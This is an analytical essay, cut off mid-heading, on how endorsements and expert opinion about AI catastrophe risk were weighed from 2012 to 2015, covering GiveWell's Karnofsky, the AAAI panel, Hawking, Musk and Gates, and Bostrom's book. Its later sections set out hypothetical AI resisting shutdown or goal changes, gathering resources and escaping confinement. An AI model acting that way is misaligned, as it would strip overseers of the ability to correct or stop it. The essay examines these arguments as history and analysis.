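# What the AI-risk endorsements of 2014–2015 showed about expert opinion

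## The charge that AI experts dismissed the risk

AI risk is the possibility that very capable AI systems cause a catastrophe for humanity, including extinction. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could improve its own design, that the improved version could do the same, and that people would soon be unable to keep up. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It could end in a superintelligence, a machine well above the best humans in almost every field. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's proposal and describes their organisation's aim as reducing the risk that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe. The organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit that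 had warned about AI risk since the early 2000s. In 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Around 2012, critics of the Singularity Institute often said that the people who knew most about AI did not share its worry. This objection carried particular weight in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find where money and work do the most good. One of the movement's central organisations is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell at first looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programmes, mostly in areas such as international aid. In 2011 it opened GiveWell Labs, which would consider any giving opportunity, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) grew out of it. GiveWell's followers kept asking for its opinion of the Singularity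 Institute, and Karnofsky took on the evaluation.

Karnofsky's fullest statement is a long post of May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He understood the Institute to argue that within perhaps 20 to 100 years someone may create an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would probably have a "utility function", a rule that scores possible states of the world, and would act to make the score as high as it could. Because it would be so much more capable than people, it would be able to reshape the world to that end, and nobody would be able to stop it. The things people value are a tiny subset of the things a rule could reward, so unless the builders took great care, the machine would in effect wipe humanity out. The Institute called a machine with acceptable goals "Friendly" and wanted to work out the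 theory needed to build one. Today the problem of giving a powerful AI system goals that match what people want is more commonly called the value alignment problem.

### Karnofsky's early doubts

Karnofsky first encountered these ideas in 2007 and described his reaction in a 2016 Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle to him, he thought it could be among the most important developments in history, and he saw no particular reason to assume that its goals would suit people. But he felt unqualified to judge whether the Institute's ideas were important, so he looked at who had endorsed them and found almost nobody with relevant-seeming expertise. He considered this "the most important data point about it" and took it, along with the wider impression that the ideas were "wacky", as a sign that good objections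 existed somewhere.

This is deference, which means adopting the view of people one takes to be experts instead of judging the argument oneself. Karnofsky still took the subject seriously. In GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote of "enormous risks and upsides" from AI and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think a donation to the Institute would do much good.

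In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the Singularity Institute, which was then spending about $500,000 a year. He told them that his own intuitions did not matter much because he knew so little about AI research, so he watched what people better placed to judge did. He said the more famous ones mostly ignored the Institute's arguments, and the people he knew personally who seemed best able to evaluate the arguments disagreed with them along the same lines he did. He added that many impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's conference, but few explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission.

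The Institute's representatives answered by naming the investor Peter Thiel, who had supplied $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the previous year, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good intellectual rebuttal, had not found one, and had become a donor. Karnofsky knew about Thiel but not about Tallinn, and he said that talking with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind.

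Neither man was an AI researcher, so their endorsements were weak evidence of expert opinion. Tallinn's search is more interesting than his fame because it roughly tested whether researchers had objections they had not published. If they did, several days of asking might have turned some up. But the search was short, and Karnofsky heard about it from the people whose case it helped.

Karnofsky said he had seen few "knockdown" replies to the Institute's arguments, but that this was perhaps because the best-placed people were more or less ignoring them. If so, the lack of rebuttals and the lack of endorsements both deserve little weight, since people who have not examined an argument are in no position to rebut or endorse it.

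Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is a transcript, edited by both men, of their phone conversation that May. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". He explained the field's silence differently, saying that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the issues. He cited one insider, Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's main thinker, annoying as it might be to admit that he was right.

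None of this settled the matter for Karnofsky, whose objection on the call had little to do with endorsements. He doubted that anyone could do useful safety work so early, and compared the attempt to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the Institute's concepts were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to whatever actually happened.

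### The 2012 post and the inference behind it

By May 2012 Karnofsky trusted his own objections more than he had a year earlier, and he opened his post with them. He thought an all-powerful machine built to maximize even a carefully designed "Friendly" goal would very probably lead to disaster. He also thought the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI and that its scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He then turned to the organisation and listed a "lack of impressive endorsements" among its failings. He reasoned that, because the implications were so enormous, the Institute should have won better endorsements if it had argued its case well.

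Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he counted neither. He had seen no on-record statement from either man agreeing with the Institute's specific views, and their talks at the Summit made him suspect that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI is catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to treat safety as a matter of transparency and strong institutions. They might have backed the Institute out of a general enthusiasm for ambitious technology. Clear public statements from the two men endorsing the Institute's arguments and the importance of its research would have shifted Karnofsky's views "somewhat". This standard was demanding but sensible, because he wanted to know exactly what an endorser had endorsed.

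Taken by itself, the passage in the 2012 post is a criticism of the Institute's competence. The larger inference, about what experts privately believed, appears in the 2016 document, where Karnofsky reconstructed how he had been thinking four years before. In steps:

1. The more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of people has deep expertise in it, with credentials that outsiders can recognise.
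2. The people with expertise that seems relevant to AI risk do not endorse the Institute's argument.
3. The easiest explanation is that they have strong counterarguments and are not bothering to engage.

Karnofsky had a guess about what the experts' hidden counterarguments were. Google Maps, he pointed out, is a "tool": it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides what to do. An "agent" would carry out the best-scoring action by itself. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he asked why people assumed that an AGI would be an agent with goals of its own. Friends of his in technical fields often found this distinction intuitive, and the Institute's supporters had no answer that satisfied him. He came to suspect that computer scientists had had this objection in mind all along.

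The reasoning is respectable, and most people use something like it every day, but its weak point is inferring counterarguments from silence. Silence is evidence of hidden counterarguments only to the extent that experts who had them would be more likely to keep quiet than experts who did not. Researchers might never have come across the argument, as Tallinn thought, or might have seen no connection with their work. Karnofsky complained that the Institute had a flattering explanation, that others rejected its arguments because they were less rational, and he was right that this gave the Institute no reason to improve. But the fact that this explanation was self-serving did not show that experts had counterarguments. Karnofsky himself had given up the inference by 2015.

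Expert opinion mattered so much to donors partly because both Karnofsky and the Institute's leaders had rejected an argument for giving even when success was extremely unlikely. Many of the Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone tells an unsupported story with vast stakes and the listener hands over money because no probability seems low enough to justify refusing. Once both sides agreed that the probability had to be appreciable, someone had to judge it, and a donor who did not trust his own technical judgment would look for someone else's.

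*Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gave the official response in July. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director the previous November, mostly conceded this point. He wrote that the complaint was "generally true", in spite of three celebrity endorsements on the Institute's donation page. As far as he knew, the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and it was now going to. This offers a mundane explanation for at least part of the silence, though one would expect an organisation that had asked and failed to say the same.

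Muehlhauser thought a textbook was stronger evidence than the celebrity endorsements. The latest edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading text in the field, spent three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI. It discussed the work of Yudkowsky and of Steve Omohundro, another researcher linked to the Institute, but not the much larger academic field of machine ethics. So Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the textbook, knew the argument and thought students should too, though this does not show that they agreed with it.

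He also quoted Yudkowsky's reply to the guess about tools, which was that experts who had thought about how to make advanced AI safe had not converged on that idea or any other. Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AI. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured machines that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive. Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had each written that the Institute was silly to pursue Friendly AI when the solution was obviously something else, and each proposed a different solution. If this is right, it is evidence against the theory that the field was silent because of one strong argument. It does not especially help the Institute either, because these people knew its case and had rejected it in print.

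### What AI researchers had said by then

A group of leading AI researchers had already considered the question and published a view, which Karnofsky did not mention in his post. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the field, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI on society. AAAI lists 25 panelists, among them Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. Their task included examining concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". After several months of discussion by email and phone, much of the group met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

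The two chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, issued an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They wrote that the panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and were skeptical overall, both of the explosion and of any "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. But the panelists also felt that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Some wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to clarify how likely it was.

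This is much better evidence than silence that prominent researchers had doubts, but it is weak evidence that they had strong counterarguments. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but they did not say what the rationale was. They came closest in a comparison with 1975, where they remarked that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress that its own scientists sometimes found disappointing. If slow progress was the main reason for comfort, faster progress would remove that comfort. That seems to be roughly what happened to Selman, one of the chairs. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, he recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he reported,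 the sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers.

The panel has other limits as a measure of opinion. The chairs summarised a discussion and reported no vote, no probabilities and no account of who dissented. Selection bias is also possible, since the twenty-five invited scientists may not have represented their field. They may have been more interested in the long term than their colleagues, or more anxious to calm the public, so it is hard to say which way any bias would tilt the result. The report was also still labelled "interim" when it reappeared in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

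### Others who made a similar appeal

Karnofsky is the best-documented example of an effective altruist citing expert opinion as a reason to doubt AI risk. Others in the movement came close to making the same argument, or reached his conclusion for different reasons.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's post, defended the general principle a year later in *Common sense as a prior* (2013). He advised people to start from what a broad range of trustworthy people believe and to depart from it only with good evidence that their own judgment is more reliable on the point in question. Winning arguments is not enough, he argued, because the world's smartest creationist would easily beat an ordinary high-school student in a debate about evolution, yet the student should hardly change his mind. Beckstead thought that effective altruists probably shared blind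 spots and could not justify high confidence in many of their more unusual views. He recommended testing such views by trying to convince a wide range of impressive people by rational means. He offered this as a general rule and did not oppose work on the far future, but someone who accepts the rule has an obvious reason to care whether AI researchers can be persuaded.

In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, Peter Wildeford (2013) agreed that the far future is the most important thing but was wary of projects that promise a very high impact under a lot of uncertainty, such as those meant to reduce the risk of extinction. He objected that such causes were unproven, and a list of eminent supporters would do little to answer that. Some donors, by contrast, wanted expert opinion and went to collect it, as the programmer Jeff Kaufman did a few years later.

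Outside the movement, Karnofsky's verdict soon became evidence in its own right. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argued that worry about unfriendly AI diverted philanthropy from better causes, and cited GiveWell's refusal to endorse any of the groups involved. There is something circular here. GiveWell had held back partly because experts had not endorsed the Institute, and now GiveWell's holding back was a reason for others to doubt. Deference can travel down a chain like this without anyone along the way having examined the argument again. (Karnofsky had examined it, at length, but the contributor's readers would not learn that from a bare refusal.)

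### Four things "concern" can mean

Karnofsky had asked for endorsements of the Institute's specific arguments. People who call an expert "concerned about AI" usually mean something looser. The phrase can refer to at least four separate claims, and an expert may accept one and reject another.

1. Research on safe and beneficial AI is worth doing. The AAAI panelists accepted this when they backed work on verifying how complex systems behave, and they accepted it while doubting that anyone would lose control of such systems on a large scale. An engineer who wants better tests for self-driving cars accepts it too, and may never have thought about extinction.

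2. People will probably build human-level AI. Surveys often speak of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in the early polls meant AI that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human; later surveys define it differently. Kurzweil is the standard example of someone who holds this claim without much fear. He predicted a technological singularity and, as Karnofsky understood him, expected transparency and strong institutions to keep it safe.

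3. Such AI carries a real chance of catastrophe. Tallinn's "double digits" is a strong version. The phrase "real chance" has no fixed size, and two people who both assent to it may have 1 percent and 50 percent in mind. Karnofsky assented in 2011, when he told the Institute he agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, which means a threat of extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects.

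4. Work on that danger deserves priority now, ahead of other uses of the same money and talent. Muehlhauser argued for this on the grounds that the technical problems might take a long time to solve, that the incentives to build AI are stronger than the incentives to be careful with it, and that the change might come soon and quickly. Karnofsky stopped short of it in 2011 because he expected that work done so early would turn out to be irrelevant. Nor does the claim commit anyone to a particular organisation. In 2012 Karnofsky thought that reducing threats of extinction was a promising cause for philanthropy, and he still advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund for later rather than give it to the Singularity Institute.

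## Warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates

Between May 2014 and January 2015, physicist Stephen Hawking, SpaceX and Tesla CEO Elon Musk, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates publicly warned that AI might endanger humanity. People who wanted more work on AI risk could now cite well-known names. But the three men's warnings differed, and the press sometimes dropped their hedges.

### What each of them said

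Hawking spoke first. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, which he wrote with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that Muehlhauser had cited to Karnofsky. The Hollywood film *Transcendence* was then in cinemas, and the four worried that it would tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

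They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that a machine that did so might set off Good's intelligence explosion. They wrote that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". Yet they saw little serious research on the problem outside four small nonprofit institutes, including MIRI. They compared this neglect to answering aliens who say they will arrive in a few decades by telling them to call when they get here.

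Of the four claims that "concern" can cover, the authors plainly made the first, that the research is worth doing. They said less than is often assumed about the second, that people will probably build superhuman machines, writing only that nothing rules such machines out. They described the third, a real chance of catastrophe, with "might" and "potentially" and gave no probability. They came close to the fourth, that the research deserves priority now, by asking what everyone could do "now" to improve the odds.

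Musk's best-known early warning was a tweet on 2 August 2014 recommending *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about how such a machine might arise and why it would be hard to control. Musk added that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", which is the third claim with a hedge. On 24 October, an audience member asked him about AI at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he answered that if he were to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He then made the remark that people remember, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Live Science's headline writer presented the guess as fact. Even with the hedge, Musk was ranking AI above other dangers and asking governments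 to act, which is closer to the fourth claim than the tweet was.

In November he went further, apparently by accident. A comment under his name on the website Edge said there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, "10 years at most". He added that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had just bought, had no idea how fast the field was moving. The comment soon disappeared. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople told reporters that it was authentic but that he had meant to email it privately to Edge's founder. In a Reddit session two months later, which TheBlaze (2015) quoted, Musk said that the timeframe was "not immediate" and that AI safety needed a lot more work. The two remarks are arguably consistent, since five years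 is not immediate, but the second alone would not suggest a risk within five years.

Hawking's most quoted sentence dates from 2 December 2014: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He was answering an interviewer's question about his new speech system, which used a simple form of AI to predict his next word. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes the sentence with "I think" at the start, which the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* leaves out. Hawking reasoned that a full AI would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. This is the third claim, conditional on someone building such a machine. In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not say when that might happen or what anyone should do about it.

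The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot and took a milder view. He thought people would stay in charge for "a decently long time" and was betting on a good outcome. But he also expected full AI within a few decades, and he said nobody could know whether it would help humanity, ignore it or "conceivably" destroy it.

Gates answered questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015 (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and their intelligence to be "strong enough to be a concern" a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. These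 statements amount to the second claim and a mild form of the third, but he did not say how much of a threat superintelligence would be. A week earlier he had told the journalist Steven Levy that the problem deserved study, which is the first claim, and that he had no wish to "stop things or slow things down".

Gates had not always held this view, and it kept changing. In May 2013 he told a television audience that AI to match the human mind would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says", and that climate change came first (Emerj, *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*). In January 2016 he thought the risk was worth watching but not pressing. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reported that in July 2023 he was playing down fears that AI would destroy humanity. He did not call for the world to treat the risks of AI as its "top priority"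 until an August 2026 interview, after he had looked closely at Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code (*Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Citing him in 2015 as a supporter of the fourth claim was therefore probably premature by about eleven years.

### The reply that none of them built AI

The journalist Erik Sofge was already interviewing researchers for a magazine story when Gates gave his warning. Within days, he published their replies early in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He said he had chosen them for their work in machine learning and deep learning, not for anything they had said about superintelligence. This was a sensible precaution, but he named only four people: Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the two founders of a startup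 called Vicarious.

Musk said he had invested in Vicarious to "keep an eye" on AI, which made it a good company for Sofge to check. Musk had also written that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety. Sofge asked Vicarious's founders what they were doing about superintelligence, and concluded from their answer that they were doing nothing. Musk may have had other companies in mind, but the one Sofge could check did not fit his description.

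Sofge concluded that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". His interviews support a narrower claim. By his own account, what the researchers had in common was the view that superintelligence was far off. LeCun called Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons exaggerated but also said that people had misinterpreted it, and Bengio, in Sofge's words, did not slam the door on the future. Bengio was sharper in the magazine version, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, where he complained of "fear-mongering" that might drive away students and investors and might even lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. Such consequences give researchers a reason to play down the danger in public, whatever they believe about it.

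A month later the news site Fusion profiled Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was now at the Chinese search company Baidu. The piece also appears as *The case against killer robots* on Splinter and on Robohub, where it is dated 27 February 2015. Ng said, "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil." He said he did not work on the problem for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, because it might matter in hundreds or thousands of years but nobody could usefully work on it now. Asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, he said that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and the interviewer noted that this did not answer the question. Ng rejected the fourth claim but left the third open for a distant future, so the disagreement was mostly about dates.

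In a counterexample from the same profile, Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google. So at least one leading builder of AI wanted precautions, although this does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

The last of the three replies came in May from Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft manager, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). Naam wrote of Hawking, Musk and Gates that "None of them are AI researchers", disclosed that he was not one either, and quoted four people who were. One of his quotations from Ng is also in the Fusion profile, and he took LeCun's from one of Sofge's interviews, so treating the three articles as separate samples of the field would count some people twice. Scott Alexander, a blogger who published a counter-list of worried researchers later that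 month, made a similar complaint.

Two of Naam's other witnesses gave reasons for their views. Michael Littman of Brown University called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic, and pointed to nearer dangers such as trading programs that crash the economy. His criticism does not apply to the Independent article, which warned about losing control and did not mention consciousness, though Musk's talk of a demon made the confusion easy. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence objected that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy", since a smart machine need not have goals of its own. LeCun had drawn the same distinction for Sofge. It is very close to Karnofsky's point about tools and agents, which he had guessed computer scientists held privately. The guess was partly right, since three years later two prominent computer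 scientists were saying something like it in public. But they stated the objection only briefly, and the Institute's supporters had been arguing about it since 2012.

### What able outsiders can show

The three warnings did make it hard to maintain, after 2014, that only cranks took the ideas seriously. Karnofsky had been put off in 2007 partly by the impression that they were "wacky". Hawking, Musk and Gates could all follow a technical argument and had reputations to lose, so the fact that they had not found an obvious mistake in this one is some evidence that it has none.

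The warnings are much weaker evidence on questions that need knowledge of the field, such as how far away human-level AI is. A writer for the Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, calls people who are expert in one area and pass judgment in another "epistemic trespassers". The writer's example is James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator* and said that he had warned everyone in 1984. Musk and Gates were closer to the subject than Cameron, but some readers still confused fame with expertise. A blogger at Econlib (2017) would not feel reassured until Hawking, Musk, Gates, Bostrom and "all the other experts" were, and inferred that the experts in the field were sharply divided. That may have been true, but the opinions of Hawking, Musk and Gates cannot show it, because all three were outside the field.

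Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed such statements from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He called the speakers' knowledge of AI "questionable" and described an overall absence of experts from the debate. That absence seems overstated for early 2015, when journalists were quoting LeCun, Bengio and Ng. But it is a fair warning that a view few specialists have examined can spread widely because a famous person holds it.

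These statements also don't show what researchers believed, as people on the worried side admitted. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, that coverage of the three men left readers to wonder what AI researchers thought. Katja Grace (2017), who surveys AI researchers, pointed out in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a good collection of quotations shows that a worry is no longer a fringe view, but that it is hard to see the distribution of opinion without knowing how many big names there are in total and which ones get published. In 2026 Gates made a claim about insiders, saying that people who understand the technology are "very worried" in private and keep quiet because they need to raise money. This reverses Karnofsky's earlier inference, with hidden fears in place of hidden counterarguments.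 Gates knows many of these people, so his claim is better evidence than a guess based on their silence, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Whether the warnings were independent

Three endorsements are stronger evidence than one only if the endorsers reached their views at least partly on their own. Suppose a clever outsider is twice as likely to endorse the argument for AI risk if it is sound as if it is unsound. Three independent endorsements then multiply the odds that it is sound by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but if the second and third endorsers merely repeat the first, the three together multiply the odds by only 2.

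Some of the dependence is on record. Musk recommended Bostrom's book alongside his first famous warning, and Gates said that he agreed with Musk. In March 2015, at a forum in China with Musk, Gates said that he would "highly recommend" the book, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tegmark (2015) reported with pleasure in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that Gates also praised the Future of Life Institute's new research programme, which Musk had just given $10 million to fund.

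Bostrom's book does not account for all of these warnings. A reporter at The Fiscal Times (2015) wrote that the concerns Gates shared with Musk came from Bostrom's work, but Musk had told an interviewer in June 2014, before the book came out, that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome" in AI. The Independent article also came before the book. Tegmark organised it, and The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest* credits him with having "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries". CSER's website listed Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as advisors, so three of the four signatories advised one of the four institutes that the article named. Tegmark had co-founded another. The notes at the foot of the article list the signatories' university posts and prizes but not these ties. The ties don't make the warning insincere, because people who worry about a problem tend to join the groups that work on it, but they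 do mean that the four signatures represent one circle's view rather than four separate discoveries.

Two people's opinions can still have some value as separate evidence when both have read the same book. Two referees who read the same paper can each catch an error that the other missed, and Gates and Musk may both have thought hard about Bostrom's argument. But outsiders will all miss an error that only a specialist would notice, so adding more outsiders does not help catch it.

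Russell's name matters more than its place in the headlines suggests, because he was the only computer scientist among the four authors, and a leading one, so he could have caught an error that only a specialist would notice. Naam's list of worried people included Hawking but not Russell, who had signed the same article. Russell's signature alone doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him, but it does refute the claim that nobody who understood AI was worried.

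## How AI researchers received Bostrom's Superintelligence

Russell's signature on a newspaper article showed one leading researcher's position. A few months later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length argument, and over the next year several other well-known researchers accepted or attacked it in print.

### The argument in four steps

The case that Bostrom (2014) made in *Superintelligence* runs roughly as follows.

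1. Superintelligence is possible, and could arrive soon after human-level AI. Bostrom looked at several routes, including genetic enhancement of people and links between brains and computers, and thought AI the most plausible. He modelled the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine does most of that work itself, every gain adds to the effort, and growth may speed up. He could not exclude a slow rise, but he took seriously a leap within a few years or even hours, after which one project might be too far ahead for anyone to stop.

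2. Its goals need not match people's. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis: nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Miles Brundage, who studied the governance of new technology, gave an example in a 2015 review (Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*). He saw no logical contradiction in an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass.

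3. Nearly any goal gives the machine reasons to gather resources and resist correction. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Muehlhauser illustrated it in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) with a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi. More computers would yield more digits. People who might switch it off or change its goal would mean fewer digits, so it has a reason to stop them, without any hatred of people.

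4. People therefore have to solve the problem of control before they build such a machine, because one with bad goals would prevent anyone from replacing it. Bostrom doubted that confinement would hold something much cleverer than its keepers. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, this doubt is what leads to the conclusion that the machine's own goals have to be right. And goals are hard to write down. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI, told to keep people safe and happy, that would seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

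Bostrom tried to keep his argument separate from any forecast. In the book's preface he wrote that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was close, or that anyone could predict precisely when one would come. In the first chapter he reports a poll of AI researchers, but he also points out that since the 1940s people have often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has slipped by about a year every year.

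So Bostrom needs to claim only that people will probably build human-level AI eventually. His claim that work on controlling it deserves priority now depends on how long that work would take. If human-level AI is sixty years away and control needs forty years of work, the work could start twenty years from now, but if control needs seventy, people are already late. A critic who mentions only the sixty years has not answered him. A harder objection to meet is that work done so early would be useless, as Karnofsky and Amodei had argued in 2011.

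### Russell and "The Myth of AI"

The first prominent clash took place on Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes conversations among scientists. On 14 November 2014 it carried *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier was reacting to news reports about Musk and Hawking, although Brockman's introduction named Bostrom's book as part of the background. Lanier considered the idea of a coming superintelligence a new religion that does practical harm. He argued that translation software, for example, depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, and that the illusion of a machine that is intelligent on its own helps companies avoid paying them.

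Lanier rejected the third claim, that AI itself carries a real chance of catastrophe. He imagined cheap, 3D-printed killer drones and argued that society should worry about the drones, not the AI, because the deaths would be the same whether terrorists or an AI sent them. Muehlhauser replied that this was like crediting humanity's rule over the planet to its hands rather than its intelligence. Lanier did not consider that a machine that plans better than people can acquire weapons it did not start with.

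Eighteen people commented. Only two of them, Rodney Brooks and Stuart Russell, had made their careers in AI research, and they took opposite sides.

Brooks had suggested that dangerous AI was centuries away. Russell replied that a breakthrough can come within hours of an expert calling it impossible, and gave an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

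One famous case shows that this can happen but not how often, and more than five years passed between Szilard's idea and the uranium experiment that convinced him the world was in trouble. Russell himself wrote that the history proved nothing about AI, and that concern required only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster. Donors were using a higher standard than that. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had both refused to justify giving by tiny probabilities, and Russell did not indicate whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

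Russell's account of the danger was more useful, because he put Bostrom's second and third steps into the ordinary language of his field. AI researchers build systems that make good decisions, where "good" means scoring well on an objective that a person has supplied. If the objective covers only some of the things people care about, the system will often push the others to extremes for a small gain in its score. A car told only to minimise travel time, for example, might drive so roughly that its passengers feel sick. This requires neither consciousness nor ill will. Russell wrote that making such systems better at decisions was the mainstream goal of AI research, so the danger came from the field achieving its own goal. He wanted researchers to treat alignment with human values as part of AI, much as containment is part of fusion research, and he did not want regulation of basic research.

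Two months later Russell credited Bostrom and Omohundro by name. In his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, he wrote that mismatched values in very capable machines could lead to "perhaps even species-ending problems". He also gave a more immediate reason for the research, that household robots and self-driving cars will need to share many human values too. This let him recommend the work without settling how likely a catastrophe was.

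Russell later wrote his own book, *Human Compatible* (2019). In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander treated it as "crystallized proof" that leading scientists had come to consider AI safety worth a book, though it shows this about only one of them. Other working researchers agreed with Bostrom, but the clearest example among the Edge essayists, Omohundro, was largely agreeing with an argument about self-preservation and resources that he himself had published in 2008. MIRI listed both Omohundro and Russell as advisors.

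### The objection that AI is too far off

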